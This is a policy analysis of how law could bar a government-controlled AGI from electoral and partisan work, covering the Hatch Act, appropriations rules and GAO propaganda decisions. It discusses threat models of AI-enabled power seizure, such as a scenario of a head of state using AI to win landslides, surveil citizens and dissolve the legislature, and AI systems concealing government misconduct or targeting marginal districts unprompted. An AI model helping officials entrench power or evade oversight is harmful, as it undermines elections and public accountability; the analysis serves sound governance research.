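# Defining prohibited electoral and partisan uses of a state-controlled AGI

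## What a state-controlled AGI is and why its use in elections needs a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A state-controlled AGI is one that a government owns, runs or can direct, including a private company's model supplied under government orders or contract. A government could use such a system to answer citizens' questions, process benefit claims, draft regulations and plan for floods, but its leaders could also use the system to stay in office.

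Few people would object to the benefit claims, but most would object to a president's re-election campaign running on the treasury's computers. A lot of ordinary government work, however, both serves the public and helps the people in office politically. A letter about a new tax credit tells families about money they can claim, and it also makes them think better of whoever introduced the credit. A rule that allows the letter but prohibits the campaign has to define the difference between them.

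An electoral use of the system is meant to change who wins an election or how people vote, such as a message that discourages turnout in one district. A partisan use helps or harms a party, a candidate or a party-linked group, whether or not an election is near. For example, a governing party might order a dossier on an opposition leader two years before the next vote.

A definition may be needed before anyone builds AGI. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Executive Functions, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the AI of the next three to five years could massively increase a US president's control over the executive branch.

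### How a state could come to control one

The most direct route to state control is a national project, in which the government builds the most advanced AI itself or takes over the companies that do. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not hold what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control.

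*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could seize power with AI, describes both benefits and risks of centralising AI development in a single project. Such a project might ease the race between developers and protect its models better against theft. But it would have no rival of similar ability to check its work, and a few people at the top could more easily keep the best capabilities to themselves. The researchers advise against centralising unless other risks demand it, and they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation.

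In a partnership, companies build the system while the state funds, supervises or steers them. How much protection this gives depends on the terms. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends governing boards with several independent stakeholders, compulsory outside audits and expiry clauses. It also recommends drafting these terms early, because a government will probably set up such a project in a crisis and use whatever template exists.

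The third route is a contract or an order, which doesn't require the state to own anything. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, circulated a draft clause for AI contracts. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful" purpose, and the system "must not refuse" a task because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Under those terms, a vendor's ban on electioneering would have had no effect unless a law already imposed the same ban. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped both provisions in its June revision. The revised licence covers only the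 purposes named in the contract.

Governments can also pressure a vendor. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a Pentagon ultimatum that the AI company Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes", and a later order that every federal agency stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company won a preliminary injunction in that dispute in March 2026.

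For elections, it matters most whether officials can tell the system what to do. Ownership is a poor guide to this, because a ministry that rents a model can direct it just as well as one that built its own.

### What it could do for the people in office

Forethought's 2025 report lists skills that might greatly strengthen whoever has sole use of them, including campaigning well enough to win landslides and judging which deals to make, alliances to form and positions to take. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a head of state gains exclusive personal access to a vast AI workforce, and the governing party wins by landslides with precisely tuned messages and targeted influence campaigns. The same systems then monitor the population and select opponents to sue, and eventually the head of state dissolves the legislature. Most of the damage comes late in the scenario, after a period that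 looks like ordinary politics done extremely well.

The Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot* describes a commercial tool that already drafts op-eds, fundraising emails and volunteer scripts in the candidate's style. A more capable system could correspond with each voter separately and answer their objections as they arise. To do this, a campaign needs to know how to reach people and what they care about. Parties have to work to collect this information, while a government can draw on the tax returns, benefit files and licence applications it already holds.

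The same files can be used against political rivals. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines material the state already lawfully holds, such as purchased data, intelligence reports, security camera footage and mortgage applications, and searches it for possible crimes. The system would probably find thousands, and a malicious government could use it against opponents and not allies. Each case might be sound, which makes the selective targeting hard to challenge in court.

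The size of the combined advantage is uncertain. Researchers can measure persuasion by experiment, but nobody has measured superhuman skill at forming coalitions. Forethought's report acknowledges this gap and notes that a million extra researchers would plainly speed up technology, while it is much less clear what a campaign would gain from a million extra strategists.

### Why this differs from ordinary incumbency

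Incumbents have always had advantages, such as making news by doing their jobs and choosing when to announce a new hospital. Democracies tolerate much of this, partly because challengers can hire from the same pool of consultants, and partly because an incumbent who wants more than the usual advantages needs help from officials, who may refuse. A state-controlled AGI weakens both restraints.

Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing a more restricted version to the public. Forethought's report predicts that this gap in access will widen as models become more dangerous, and that heads of state will demand full access on national security grounds. According to the later Forethought post, a recent US executive order gives parts of the government privileged access to new frontier models for up to 30 days. That would make little difference in most months but could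 matter a lot in October of an election year. Giving everyone the same model would not fully close the gap, since the side with far more computing power could run far more copies for far longer. Forethought's main remedy is to share strategic capabilities widely, including with rival parties.

An AGI's ability to replace staff may matter more. A minister who wants to run a covert campaign from inside a ministry today needs writers, analysts, and people to pull the files and sign the invoices. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Rozenshtein, quoted in DiNapoli (2026), holds that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional". The Hatch Act, which restricts the political activity of US federal employees, also depends on those employees having jobs to lose.

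*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes what changes when AI systems take over the work of government employees. Unless the law requires otherwise, vendors and agencies will build the systems to obey. The systems will also keep secrets that employees might have disclosed, as employees did with the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI acting online need not reveal that it belongs to the government, so a campaign whose office is hacked, for example, may never learn whom to sue.

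One fair objection is that human officials are sometimes loyal partisans too. O'Keefe answers that one bad employee can do only limited harm, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Another objection is that AI systems leave written traces that other systems can search. The later Forethought post makes this point and describes AI as in principle much easier to audit than people. But auditors need someone to keep those traces, and the same post notes that government contracts often forbid the vendor to retain any data.

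### The rule against political gain

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that an AI system in government should carry out the institution's official role and work for the public, "not for the private or political benefit of individuals or political parties". A note specifies that the system should not be loyal merely to particular people or assist with personal political campaigns. Elsewhere, Forethought's report gives a broader version of the rule, which limits government AI to "legitimate state functions" under the oversight of several parties and forbids uses that consolidate the power of ruling officials.

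This principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open most of the hard questions that a machine or a civil servant would face in following it.

"Political benefit" is the most problematic of these terms. Competent government is popular, so a system that shortens hospital queues benefits the governing party, and nobody wants to forbid that. The rule must therefore mean a particular kind of benefit, an intended benefit, or a benefit out of proportion to the public good, but the text does not specify which. "Official role" has a similar problem at the top of government, where one person both heads the executive and leads a party, and where explaining policy to the public is part of the job. "Personal political campaigns" clearly covers a president's re-election, but it is uncertain whether it covers a referendum, a party's local candidates or an allied pressure group. The broader version, about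 consolidating power, would cover a popular budget if read literally.

The report acknowledges uncertainty about the exact wording and discusses who should interpret an unclear rule. If the system follows the private intentions of the people who wrote the rule, they gain too much power. A committee with the final say could abuse that power. A system that interprets the text itself may accept a loophole nobody foresaw. The report's firmest recommendation is to test the wording beforehand against a very large number of edge cases.

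Existing rules from companies and purchasing agencies do not fill the gap, because their authors wrote them for other problems.

Anthropic has published a model specification, a document describing how its Claude AI models should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one, as a soldier or an official might. Its examples of illegitimate conduct include manipulating elections through fraud, voter suppression or large-scale disinformation. These examples don't cover a truthful, apparently lawful and very effective campaign run for the incumbent at public expense. Here Anthropic relies on the model's judgement about whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the actors are working openly. Concealment would count against such a campaign, but an open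 one might well pass, because the document lists winning elections among the fair ways to gain power.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* draws a much sharper line, in a different place. It forbids producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. It also forbids using the company's services to decide which voters get which messages. It allows internal memos, poll summaries and help with a speech that a person will deliver. Because the policy applies to every user alike, it is a poor fit for a state. An opposition party's mass email would break the policy, but the campaigning rule alone would not stop a president's aide from using a government account to write an internal strategy memo for the president's party.

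The neutrality requirement in GSA's draft clause also fails to rule out partisan uses. Pullin and colleagues explain that it requires contractors to ensure that a system is truthful and does not slant its answers towards an ideology. A truthful, neutral answer to "in which districts would this announcement win us most votes?" meets that standard.

### What a definition triggers

How wide a definition should be depends on what happens when a request falls inside it. There are three main possibilities.

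The system can refuse prohibited requests, which stops the harm before it occurs and doesn't require a trustworthy official to step in. But a system that refuses too readily will block a flood warning because a governor's name is on it, and officials will soon demand a version without the restriction. A definition that triggers refusal should therefore cover only flagrant cases.

The system can instead wait for multi-party approval, meaning that several independent people or institutions must consent before it proceeds. Forethought's report suggests requiring several people to sign off on AI research that could serve good or bad ends, and the same approach can be used here. O'Keefe would have Congress approve whole deployments in advance in the areas most prone to abuse, possibly including prosecution and domestic intelligence. Approval suits requests that are serious but debatable. It takes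 time, which an emergency may not allow, and it offers no protection if all the approvers owe their posts to the same party.

The last possibility is to let the work go ahead, log it and review it later. Reviewers can compare the request with the official duties of the person who made it, a check that Forethought's report also proposes for AI research. They can also look for patterns across requests. One request for a summary of public opinion on housing is harmless, but forty in a month, all about marginal districts, suggest campaign work. The later post from Forethought proposes making such logs federal records and automatically flagging suspicious activity to oversight bodies. Because logging doesn't interrupt anyone's work, the definition of what to log can be very broad. Its weakness is that a review completed after an election cannot undo the result.

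One definition will struggle to serve all three. A definition narrow enough for refusal would leave most disguised campaigning unlogged. Refusing everything that should be logged would block much of the work of government press offices.

### Purpose, effect and content

A definition, whether broad or narrow, needs a test for deciding which uses it covers. A purpose test classifies a use by what the person who ordered it was trying to achieve. An effect test classifies it by its actual or likely effect on votes, and a content test by the words, style and timing of the message. Suppose a ministry asks its system to write to every household that qualifies for a heating subsidy but has not claimed it. The official in charge wants more people to claim and is not thinking about votes. The system forecasts that the letters will win the governing party two extra votes for every hundred sent. Each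 letter gives the amount, the deadline and the form, beneath a large photograph of the minister. A purpose test would allow this mailing, but an effect test would forbid it. A content test would allow it only if the ministry removed the photograph.

Now suppose the official had seen the forecast first and ordered the letters because of it. The purpose test then gives the opposite answer, even though the letter is the same and the households need the money just as much. A system given only the request cannot reliably tell the two officials apart. It can forecast effects, but a ban on everything that wins votes would punish a government for helping people. Content is the easiest of the three to check because it is all on the page. That also makes a content rule the easiest to evade, since a capable system given the list of forbidden words and photographs can write an effective letter without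 them.

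## Who is bound: the Hatch Act, officials and AI systems

The main US law against using government office to win elections is the Hatch Act of 1939. It applies to people, and whether it prohibits an act depends largely on the act's purpose. *A System Under Artificially Intelligent Strain* (Comfort, 2025) traces the law to a decades-old effort to keep party politics out of the civil service. Congress relaxed the Act in 1993, and most federal employees may now campaign in their own time. The current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Political Activities*, makes it national policy to encourage employees to exercise their political rights.

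### What the Act prohibits

Even when off duty, an employee may not use the influence of office "for the purpose of interfering with or affecting the result of an election". The regulations in eCFR's *Political Activities of Federal Employees* (2026) give examples: campaigning under an official title, coercing anyone into political activity, and asking a subordinate for unpaid campaign work.

The Act also bars employees from political activity while on duty, while wearing a uniform or official insignia, in a building where federal staff do official work, or in a government vehicle. Most staff at the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and certain other sensitive agencies face a stricter rule and may not take an active part in partisan campaigns even when they are off duty and away from work.

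Under the regulations, an activity is political if it aims at the "success or failure" of a party, of someone seeking partisan office, or of a partisan group. "Partisan" means related to a political party. A group is partisan if it has ties to a party or candidate, exists for a partisan purpose, or engages in partisan activity.

The definition of political activity has gaps because it is built around parties. The regulations treat a referendum as nonpartisan unless the question is specifically identified with a party. If an agency used an AGI to win a state ballot measure on who draws the electoral districts, whether the work counted as political activity would depend on how closely a party had tied itself to the measure.

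Another gap concerns rivals who are not yet candidates. A person becomes a candidate by seeking nomination or election, or by raising or spending money towards it. A dossier on an opposition leader two years before a vote would probably still be covered, because it also targets a party. A dossier on a television host who belongs to no party but might run one day probably would not be.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency, investigates violations and prosecutes them before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Board can reprimand, suspend, demote or remove an employee, ban the person from federal employment for up to five years, and impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000. None of these penalties would let the Board order an agency to switch off an AI system or change its instructions.

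### When an AI system does the work

The Hatch Act defines an employee as an individual who works or holds office in an executive agency. An AI system is not an individual, so it cannot violate the Act. The Act still binds an employee who instructs an AI system, just as it binds one who photocopies party leaflets during office hours.

An AI system can produce a partisan result that the official instructing it never intended. Suppose an official in a housing department tells the system to raise public support for a new rent subsidy. The system finds that opinion changes fastest among wavering voters in marginal districts, so it sends most of its messages there. The official wasn't thinking about an election, and the Board has no way to judge a system's "purpose". Under a purpose test, nobody has done anything wrong, even though a campaign manager would have chosen the same messages.

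Some of the rules also depend on what an employee knows. For example, an employee may not knowingly encourage or discourage political activity by anyone with a grant, licence or permit application pending before the employee's office. If an AI assistant that handles those applications starts mentioning the governing party's record to applicants, the official who deployed it may be unaware of it.

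The rule on subordinates also has a gap. It exists because a boss can pressure staff to work for the party, and it covers only employees under the boss's authority. An AGI under that authority can do the same work without pay or pressure, but it is not an employee, so the rule does not apply to it.

The rule on duty hours is also hard to apply to AI systems. According to Comfort, whether an employee is on duty depends on pay status, not physical location, so someone working from home during paid hours is still on duty. An AI system has no pay status. An employee could log in to the agency's system from home at ten in the evening and have it draft a month of party emails. The employee would be off duty and outside any federal building, although the servers might be in one. The ban on political activity at work does not clearly cover this.

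The Hatch Act's ban on using official authority to affect an election probably covers using a government AI system for that purpose. The regulation mentions only "authority or influence", but in 2020 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) advised that the ban also covers the use of agency resources. OSC reissued that advice as an attachment to its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025). This reading matters more for an AI system than any rule about working hours, and it would be safer in the text of the law than in an advisory opinion that the next Special Counsel can withdraw.

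Contractors are mostly outside the Act. The regulations give the example of an independent contractor, who may lawfully wear a political button on the job. By the same reasoning, a vendor's engineer could adjust a government model to favour a party without breaking this particular law. There may be an exception for personal services contractors, who work under an agency's supervision much as its own staff do. The Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions* include a 2013 opinion titled "Personal Services Contractors may be covered by the Hatch Act". An engineer who works in the agency and takes daily orders from its managers might therefore be bound, even though a colleague who changes the same model from the company's office probably is not.

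A better pattern for AI is an existing rule that depends on the equipment used as well as the person using it. An employee may drive voters to the polls in a private car but may not, even when off duty, use a vehicle that the government owns or leases. The phrase "owns or leases" would cover a rented model as well as one the state built. A similar rule could bar political activity on any AI system that the government owns, leases or directs. It would have to apply to every user, because a rule limited to "employees" would not cover the vendor's staff or the president.

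### Senior officials and the president

The Act is less strict for people near the top of government. Staff paid from the budget of the Executive Office of the President, and Senate-confirmed appointees who set national policy, may take part in political activity on duty and in their offices if their duties continue outside normal hours. This exception exists because a cabinet secretary, for example, is never clearly off duty. The ban on using official authority still applies to both groups.

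In return, the Treasury must not pay for political activity. When a trip mixes official and political business, the regulations divide the cost by time. If a secretary spends three hours in official meetings and one hour at a rally, the rally takes up a quarter of that time, so the campaign owes a quarter of what it would have paid for a wholly political trip. Nobody has to repay costs the government would have borne anyway, such as the secretary's salary, office and security detail. She may therefore hold a reception for her political party in her office, and the campaign need only pay for the catering.

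This formula works badly for an AI system. If an agency pays a flat annual fee, a month of campaign planning adds nothing to the bill, and a White House lawyer could argue that the campaign owes nothing for work that consultants would have charged millions for. One could respond that OSC counts agency resources as part of official authority. But the regulations clearly let the secretary use her office for the reception, so some resources must be exempt, and it is unclear whether a computer system is one of them. Dividing the cost by time doesn't help either, because a system can run ten thousand tasks at once.

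The Act does not cover the president or vice president. A president leads a party as well as the executive branch, and Congress did not try to separate the two jobs. *Top Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail Ahead of the Midterms* (Greene, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum both spoke at a rally in Topeka, Kansas, in October 2026. Of the two, only Burgum was subject to the Act.

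| Who instructs the system | Ban on using official authority | Ban on political activity on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Applies | Applies |
| Senior White House staff and Senate-confirmed policymakers | Applies | Does not apply, if the Treasury recovers any extra cost |
| A vendor's staff | Does not apply, with a possible exception for personal services contractors | Same |
| The president or vice president | Does not apply | Does not apply |

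The president's exemption from the Hatch Act has until now mattered less than it seems to, because a president needed staff to run a campaign from inside the government, and the Act binds the staff. With an AGI, the president can type a request for forty million personal letters to voters, and nobody involved is bound, because the president is exempt and the law does not mention AGI. If an aide passes the request on, the Act binds the aide, so a cautious president has a reason to make the request directly.

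### The 2006 midterms

OSC's investigation of the 2006 midterm elections shows how much human labour such an operation used to take. OSC examined the White House Office of Political Affairs under President George W. Bush, which was supposed to advise the president. According to the summary issued with OSC's report (Office of Special Counsel, 2011), the office became a campaign organisation that worked directly with the Republican National Committee, the party's national headquarters.

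According to the report, as quoted by the blog emptywheel, the office and the party committee first drew up a "target list" of Republicans in close races, then encouraged senior agency appointees to attend events with those candidates and get them good press. One witness believed the office expected every political appointee to volunteer, and understood that supervisors were to grant leave for "72-hour campaigns".

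A House committee report, *The Activities of the White House Office of Political Affairs*, counted over 300 events that cabinet secretaries and other senior officials attended on the office's recommendation between January and election day. OSC found that agencies misspent federal money on political trips in two ways, according to Newsday's *Report finds Bush White House violations*. They classified some political trips as official, so the Treasury paid and no campaign was asked for its share. They classified other trips correctly but failed to collect the reimbursement. Ten agencies used federal funds to send appointees to events that supported Republican candidates.

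Talking Points Memo's *Bush White House Violated Law* cites an Associated Press count of 75 briefings at 20 agencies between 2001 and 2007. At some of them, the agenda often included the party's electoral success and strategies for achieving it.

Classifying events as official or political was not always easy, even years later with the documents available. Mike Johanns, a former agriculture secretary, disputed OSC's view that two events in the last week of the campaign, a visit to a facility in Albuquerque and a roundtable, were really political. According to a note on the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Report*, OSC kept to its conclusion, and in October 2011 it issued two new advisory opinions, on political travel and political briefings, that superseded chapters three, four and five of the report. The report is still good evidence of what happened in 2006, but it is no longer OSC's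 guidance on political travel and briefings.

An AGI could do most of the 2006 staff work in an afternoon. It could rank the close races, search each department's calendar for official business in those districts, and propose trips with a respectable policy reason for every stop. A White House aide who asked for this would break the same rule the 2006 staff broke. The case is harder if a scheduling system has a standing instruction to give secretaries' visits "maximum public impact" and produces the same itinerary without anyone having mentioned a candidate. The 2006 operation also left witnesses, including the one who described the pressure to volunteer, while an investigator of the AGI version might have only the system's logs, or nothing if no one had kept them.

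### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In ordinary cases, OSC acts on a tip or its own evidence. It sends a warning letter if the violation is minor, and otherwise settles or files a complaint with the Board. Comfort notes that most cases settle. Disciplining Senate-confirmed appointees has traditionally been up to the president.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has twice changed its position on bringing cases before the Board against White House commissioned officers, the president's senior aides. FEDweek's *Prior Policy on Hatch Act and Workplace Items Caused Confusion, OSC Says* quotes OSC's traditional view that such cases would conflict with the president's statutory power to appoint these officers. In 2024 OSC filed one anyway and left the Board to decide whether it had jurisdiction. An April 2025 advisory ended that approach, and OSC again refers violations by commissioned officers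 to the president "for appropriate action". OSC also stopped filing new complaints against people who have left government, at least until it is satisfied that the Board has jurisdiction over them, so for now an official can avoid a new case by resigning before OSC files it.

The same advisory dropped a year-round ban on workplace items promoting current political figures, which OSC had come to believe burdened free speech too heavily. OSC restored older advice under which wearing a presidential candidate's campaign hat at work generally stops being political activity after election day, while party material remains banned.

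The 2026 midterm campaign strained this arrangement. By late October, at least nine of the 15 cabinet secretaries faced formal accusations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Cabinet Officials on the Campaign Trail* (2026). The alleged violations included campaigning under official titles and spending taxpayers' money on political advertisements.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, filed many of the complaints. Some of the conduct is hard to defend if CREW describes it correctly. CREW's *The Trump administration’s midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026) cites a senior counsel at the Justice Department who used an official account to write "Ohio, elect him in November!" about a candidate for governor. It also cites a press release in which the Department of Homeland Security attacked a congressional candidate by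 name, and an FBI video that identified several candidates by party. The FBI deleted the video after CREW complained.

Other cases are less clear. FBI Director Kash Patel, for example, discussed the bureau's operations on Fox News in a segment framed around the coming election, without expressly backing anyone. CREW argues that speech can violate the Act without using any particular words. If that is right, an AI system cannot screen for violations by looking for phrases such as "vote for".

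Three senior officials joined President Trump at a rally in Alaska for Senator Dan Sullivan. One of them, Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr, said he was there in a "personal capacity", and the Act does allow officials to campaign as individuals. But Carr talked about the commission's work on Alaskan broadband, shortly after Trump had announced an upcoming commission vote to invest $162 million in it. Democracy Defenders Fund objects in *Trump Administration Officials Who Spoke at Alaska Campaign Rally* (2026) that OSC has long advised cabinet officials to avoid discussing their agencies' work when they speak personally for a party. Whether or not Carr's defence holds, a state-controlled AGI could not use it, because a government system has no personal capacity to speak in.

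These remain allegations, and some come from groups that openly oppose the administration. CREW has also filed complaints against Democrats, including President Biden's press secretary Jen Psaki, whom OSC found in violation. CREW's figures are most useful as evidence of delay. In August 2026, its *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) counted six senior appointees with open investigations. The complaint against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more than a year old, and four others had been pending for more than ten months. OSC did act on other cases, taking enforcement action in dozens during the 2025 fiscal year. But it had apparently released only one report on a Senate-confirmed appointee since Trump returned to office, and that report concerned Martin O'Malley, who headed Social Security under Biden.

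OSC filed disciplinary complaints against two federal employees on the day of CREW's letter (Newhouse, 2026, *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials*). In September, the attorney general and the transportation secretary were also accused of violations (Newhouse, 2026, *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up*). No ruling on a senior official's conduct in the 2026 campaign appears to have been issued before the vote or in the weeks after it.

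On 10 November, CREW (2026) asked OSC to recommend the dismissal of Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff, for attacking or endorsing at least 13 candidates by name in his official capacity. If Trump refuses, CREW wants OSC to take the case to the Board, the step that OSC gave up in April 2025. The precedents are discouraging. In 2019 OSC recommended removing another Trump adviser, Kellyanne Conway, and Trump kept her on. OSC later found that at least 13 senior officials, including Miller, had broken the law before the 2020 election. Miller avoided discipline because he had resigned when the term ended.

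A rule for AI that relied on this enforcement process would inherit its weakest part: the more senior the person who misuses the system, the more the outcome depends on the president. The rule might also overwhelm OSC. Comfort warns that AI monitoring of employees would produce more reports of violations, some of them false, than the current process could easily handle. Checking logs of a government's AI requests could have the same effect. If a system handled ten million requests a month and flagged one in ten thousand, OSC would receive a thousand new reports every month, whereas it now receives hundreds of complaints a year.

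### Whether Congress can bind a president

Congress could try to close the largest gap by deleting the president's exemption from the definition of "employee", but this faces a serious constitutional objection. Article II gives the executive power to the president, who has to direct subordinates, explain policies and rally support for them, and much of that helps the president's party. A ban on political activity during working hours makes little sense for a president, who is always on duty. Letting a board remove a president would bypass impeachment. Courts are also reluctant to read general laws as covering the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court declined to treat the president as an "agency" without an express statement from Congress.

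Congress can make such a statement, as it did when it named the president in a law against interference with tax audits. The president's two roles can also sometimes be separated. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, the Court accepted that a president may sometimes speak unofficially, perhaps as a candidate or party leader.

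A more promising route is to regulate the system rather than the president. Congress pays for the system, and the Constitution lets no money leave the Treasury without an appropriation. Congress could therefore fund it on condition that nobody uses it for campaign work. The president could still give speeches, lead the party and order forty million letters from an AI system that the party had paid for. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court asked how far a law prevents the executive branch from carrying out the functions the Constitution assigns to it, which do not include winning the next election.

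The Hatch Act regulations already keep the Treasury from paying for senior officials' political activity, but one of their examples lets the president ride to a political event in an official motorcade without anyone repaying the cost, because it is a security expense. That reasoning does not justify campaigning with the state's AGI, because a president needs bodyguards to campaign safely, whereas every president so far has campaigned without an AGI.

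The Constitution limits the conditions Congress can attach to funding. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a spending provision that cut off the pay of three named officials, because it amounted to punishment without trial. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), a case about grants to private health organisations, the Court distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that control what recipients say outside it. By that standard, a rule barring this system from writing campaign letters looks safe, but a rule withdrawing the system from any president who campaigned does not.

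The objection would regain much of its force if the condition also covered governing. A ban on asking how the public will react to a budget would be hard to defend, because asking is part of a president's job even though the answer is useful in an election year. Restrictions on military and intelligence systems would be even harder to defend, because the president would also invoke the powers of commander in chief. No court has ruled on such a condition for an AI system.

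If the system itself refuses campaign work, nobody has to discipline a president or decide which board has jurisdiction. But someone has to control the system's instructions, and if that person serves at the president's pleasure, the president can order the refusal removed and dismiss anyone who objects.

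## Spending public resources on a party: the US appropriations rules

US appropriations rules restrict what public money can pay for, whoever gives the order, whereas the Hatch Act restricts people. Since 1951, Congress has included in its spending laws a ban on using federal funds for "publicity or propaganda". The text for the 2026 fiscal year, given in Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda*, bars any appropriation from going to such purposes within the United States, "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor", unless Congress has authorised it.

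This wording avoids two of the Hatch Act's gaps. It names contractors, so it applies to a vendor that writes party publicity with federal money. It also has no list of covered people, so the president's exemption from the Hatch Act doesn't matter. The ban may also apply to ballot measure campaigns. The Justice Department has cited a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court treated pamphlets, flyers and posters for a ballot initiative as publicity or propaganda.

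Congress has never defined "publicity or propaganda". GAO's *Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act of 2003* (2004), a legal decision on Medicare advertising, recounts how the ban began. Representative Lawrence Smith proposed it because the head of one federal agency had given 18 speeches around the country. A colleague worried that the ban would stop a government bureau from printing pamphlets on child-rearing. Smith replied that "we can well distinguish between what is propaganda and what is educational matter".

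### Three kinds of forbidden publicity

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and gives legal opinions on it, has had to distinguish them. Over decades of cases, it has settled on three categories.

The first is covert propaganda, meaning material that hides the government's role from its intended audience. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005) concerns seven ready-made anti-drug television reports. A narrator hired by the government's contractor read a script that the drug policy office had approved, and nearly 300 stations broadcast the reports to more than 22 million households. The stations knew the reports' source but the viewers did not, so GAO found a violation. Five of the seven reports cost a total of $154,398.

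Self-aggrandisement is publicity that tends to emphasise the importance of an agency or its officials. The same drug policy office called its director the "Drug Czar". GAO allowed this because journalists had apparently coined the title and the office was not using it to make the director seem more important. This category comes closest to covering the heating-subsidy letter with the minister's large photograph, although the Drug Czar decision suggests that GAO would want evidence of boasting.

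US agencies may not spend appropriated funds on purely partisan material, meaning material meant to aid a political party or its candidates. Under GAO's 2004 decision, an agency breaks this rule only when the work it paid for has no connection to its official functions or is entirely political. The Medicare flyer in that case had a political tone and left out important facts, but GAO found no violation because it also told people about real benefits.

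### One message out of 23

The most useful precedent for an AI system is GAO's *No Child Left Behind Act Video News Release and Media Analysis* (2005). The Department of Education had hired a public relations firm, Ketchum, to help explain the new school law and to find out how the press was covering it. Ketchum randomly sampled news stories published between April 2003 and January 2004 and scored each one on the outlet's reach, the story's tone and messages, and any expert quotes in favour of the law.

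Ketchum looked for 23 messages, 11 favourable and 12 unfavourable. Most were about the law itself, such as that it gave parents more choice or lacked funding. One favourable message was "The Bush Administration/the GOP [Republican Party] is committed to education". This wording appeared in only one of the six reports that Ketchum delivered.

GAO decided that the department had no appropriation it could spend on that message. A federal agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress specified and on what those purposes reasonably require. Congress had told the department to inform the public about education programmes and to measure how well they worked. Neither task required knowing whether journalists thought well of the Republican Party, and GAO could see no use for that information "except for partisan, political party purposes".

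Even so, GAO did not find that the analysis broke the propaganda ban. The six reports had cost $96,850.99, and it was virtually impossible to work out how much of that had paid for one message in one report. The department had spent little or nothing extra to include the message. GAO told the department to be more careful in future.

The first half of this reasoning suits an AI system well. GAO looked at a single item within a large and mostly proper project and asked what official use the department could have for it. It also relied on the general rule about the purposes of spending, which also covers unpublished work. Much of what an AGI could do for a campaign, such as ranking districts or predicting reactions, would never become publicity.

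The second half would work very badly for an AGI. Suppose an education ministry's AGI runs 50,000 analyses a day at a total cost of $5,000. A political adviser adds one more, at a cost of ten cents, to find out which party the parents in each district trust on schools. That analysis is a negligible share of the day's work, and the share shrinks as the ministry does more legitimate work. Yet the answer could be worth more to a campaign than everything else the system produced that day.

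A rule for AI should therefore apply to each task separately, so that a lawful project does not excuse an improper task inside it. Tasks are easier to assess separately with an AI system than they were with Ketchum, because the operator can log every request and the computing time it used.

Even when tasks are judged separately, a user may be able to avoid the rule by rewording a request. In the other reports, Ketchum had searched for the message that "the Bush Administration" was committed to education, which did not name the party, and GAO did not object. But President Bush was running for re-election in 2004, and a campaign would have found either version of the message useful. An adviser who learned that the system rejects questions about "the party" could ask about "the administration" and get much the same answer.

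### Whether facts need a label

The Education decision also covered a video that cost $38,421.06 to make and distribute. It included a finished news story about free tutoring, in which a narrator called the tutoring "a program that gets an A Plus" and signed off as if she were a reporter in Washington. The department did not tell viewers that it had made the story. GAO called this covert propaganda, rejecting the Justice Department's view of the law.

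The dispute had begun with GAO's *Video News Releases* (2004), which found similar videos about Medicare unlawful. Two months later, the Justice Department's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) reached the opposite conclusion. In the department's view, a video is covert propaganda only if it both conceals its source and advocates a point of view, as the ghost-written editorials in older cases had. It concluded that an agency can therefore accurately describe a benefit in a video without telling viewers who made it. The department also pointed out that agencies had used such videos for years, under presidents of both parties, and that members of Congress made them too.

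Congress sided with GAO in May 2005 by barring agencies from paying for any ready-made news story unless its text or audio clearly discloses that the agency prepared or funded it. The Justice Department's published opinion now carries a note that this statute supersedes it. In its Education decision that September, GAO answered that viewers need to know a report's source to judge how far to trust it. A story that hides its source is therefore no longer purely factual, because "the essential fact of attribution is missing".

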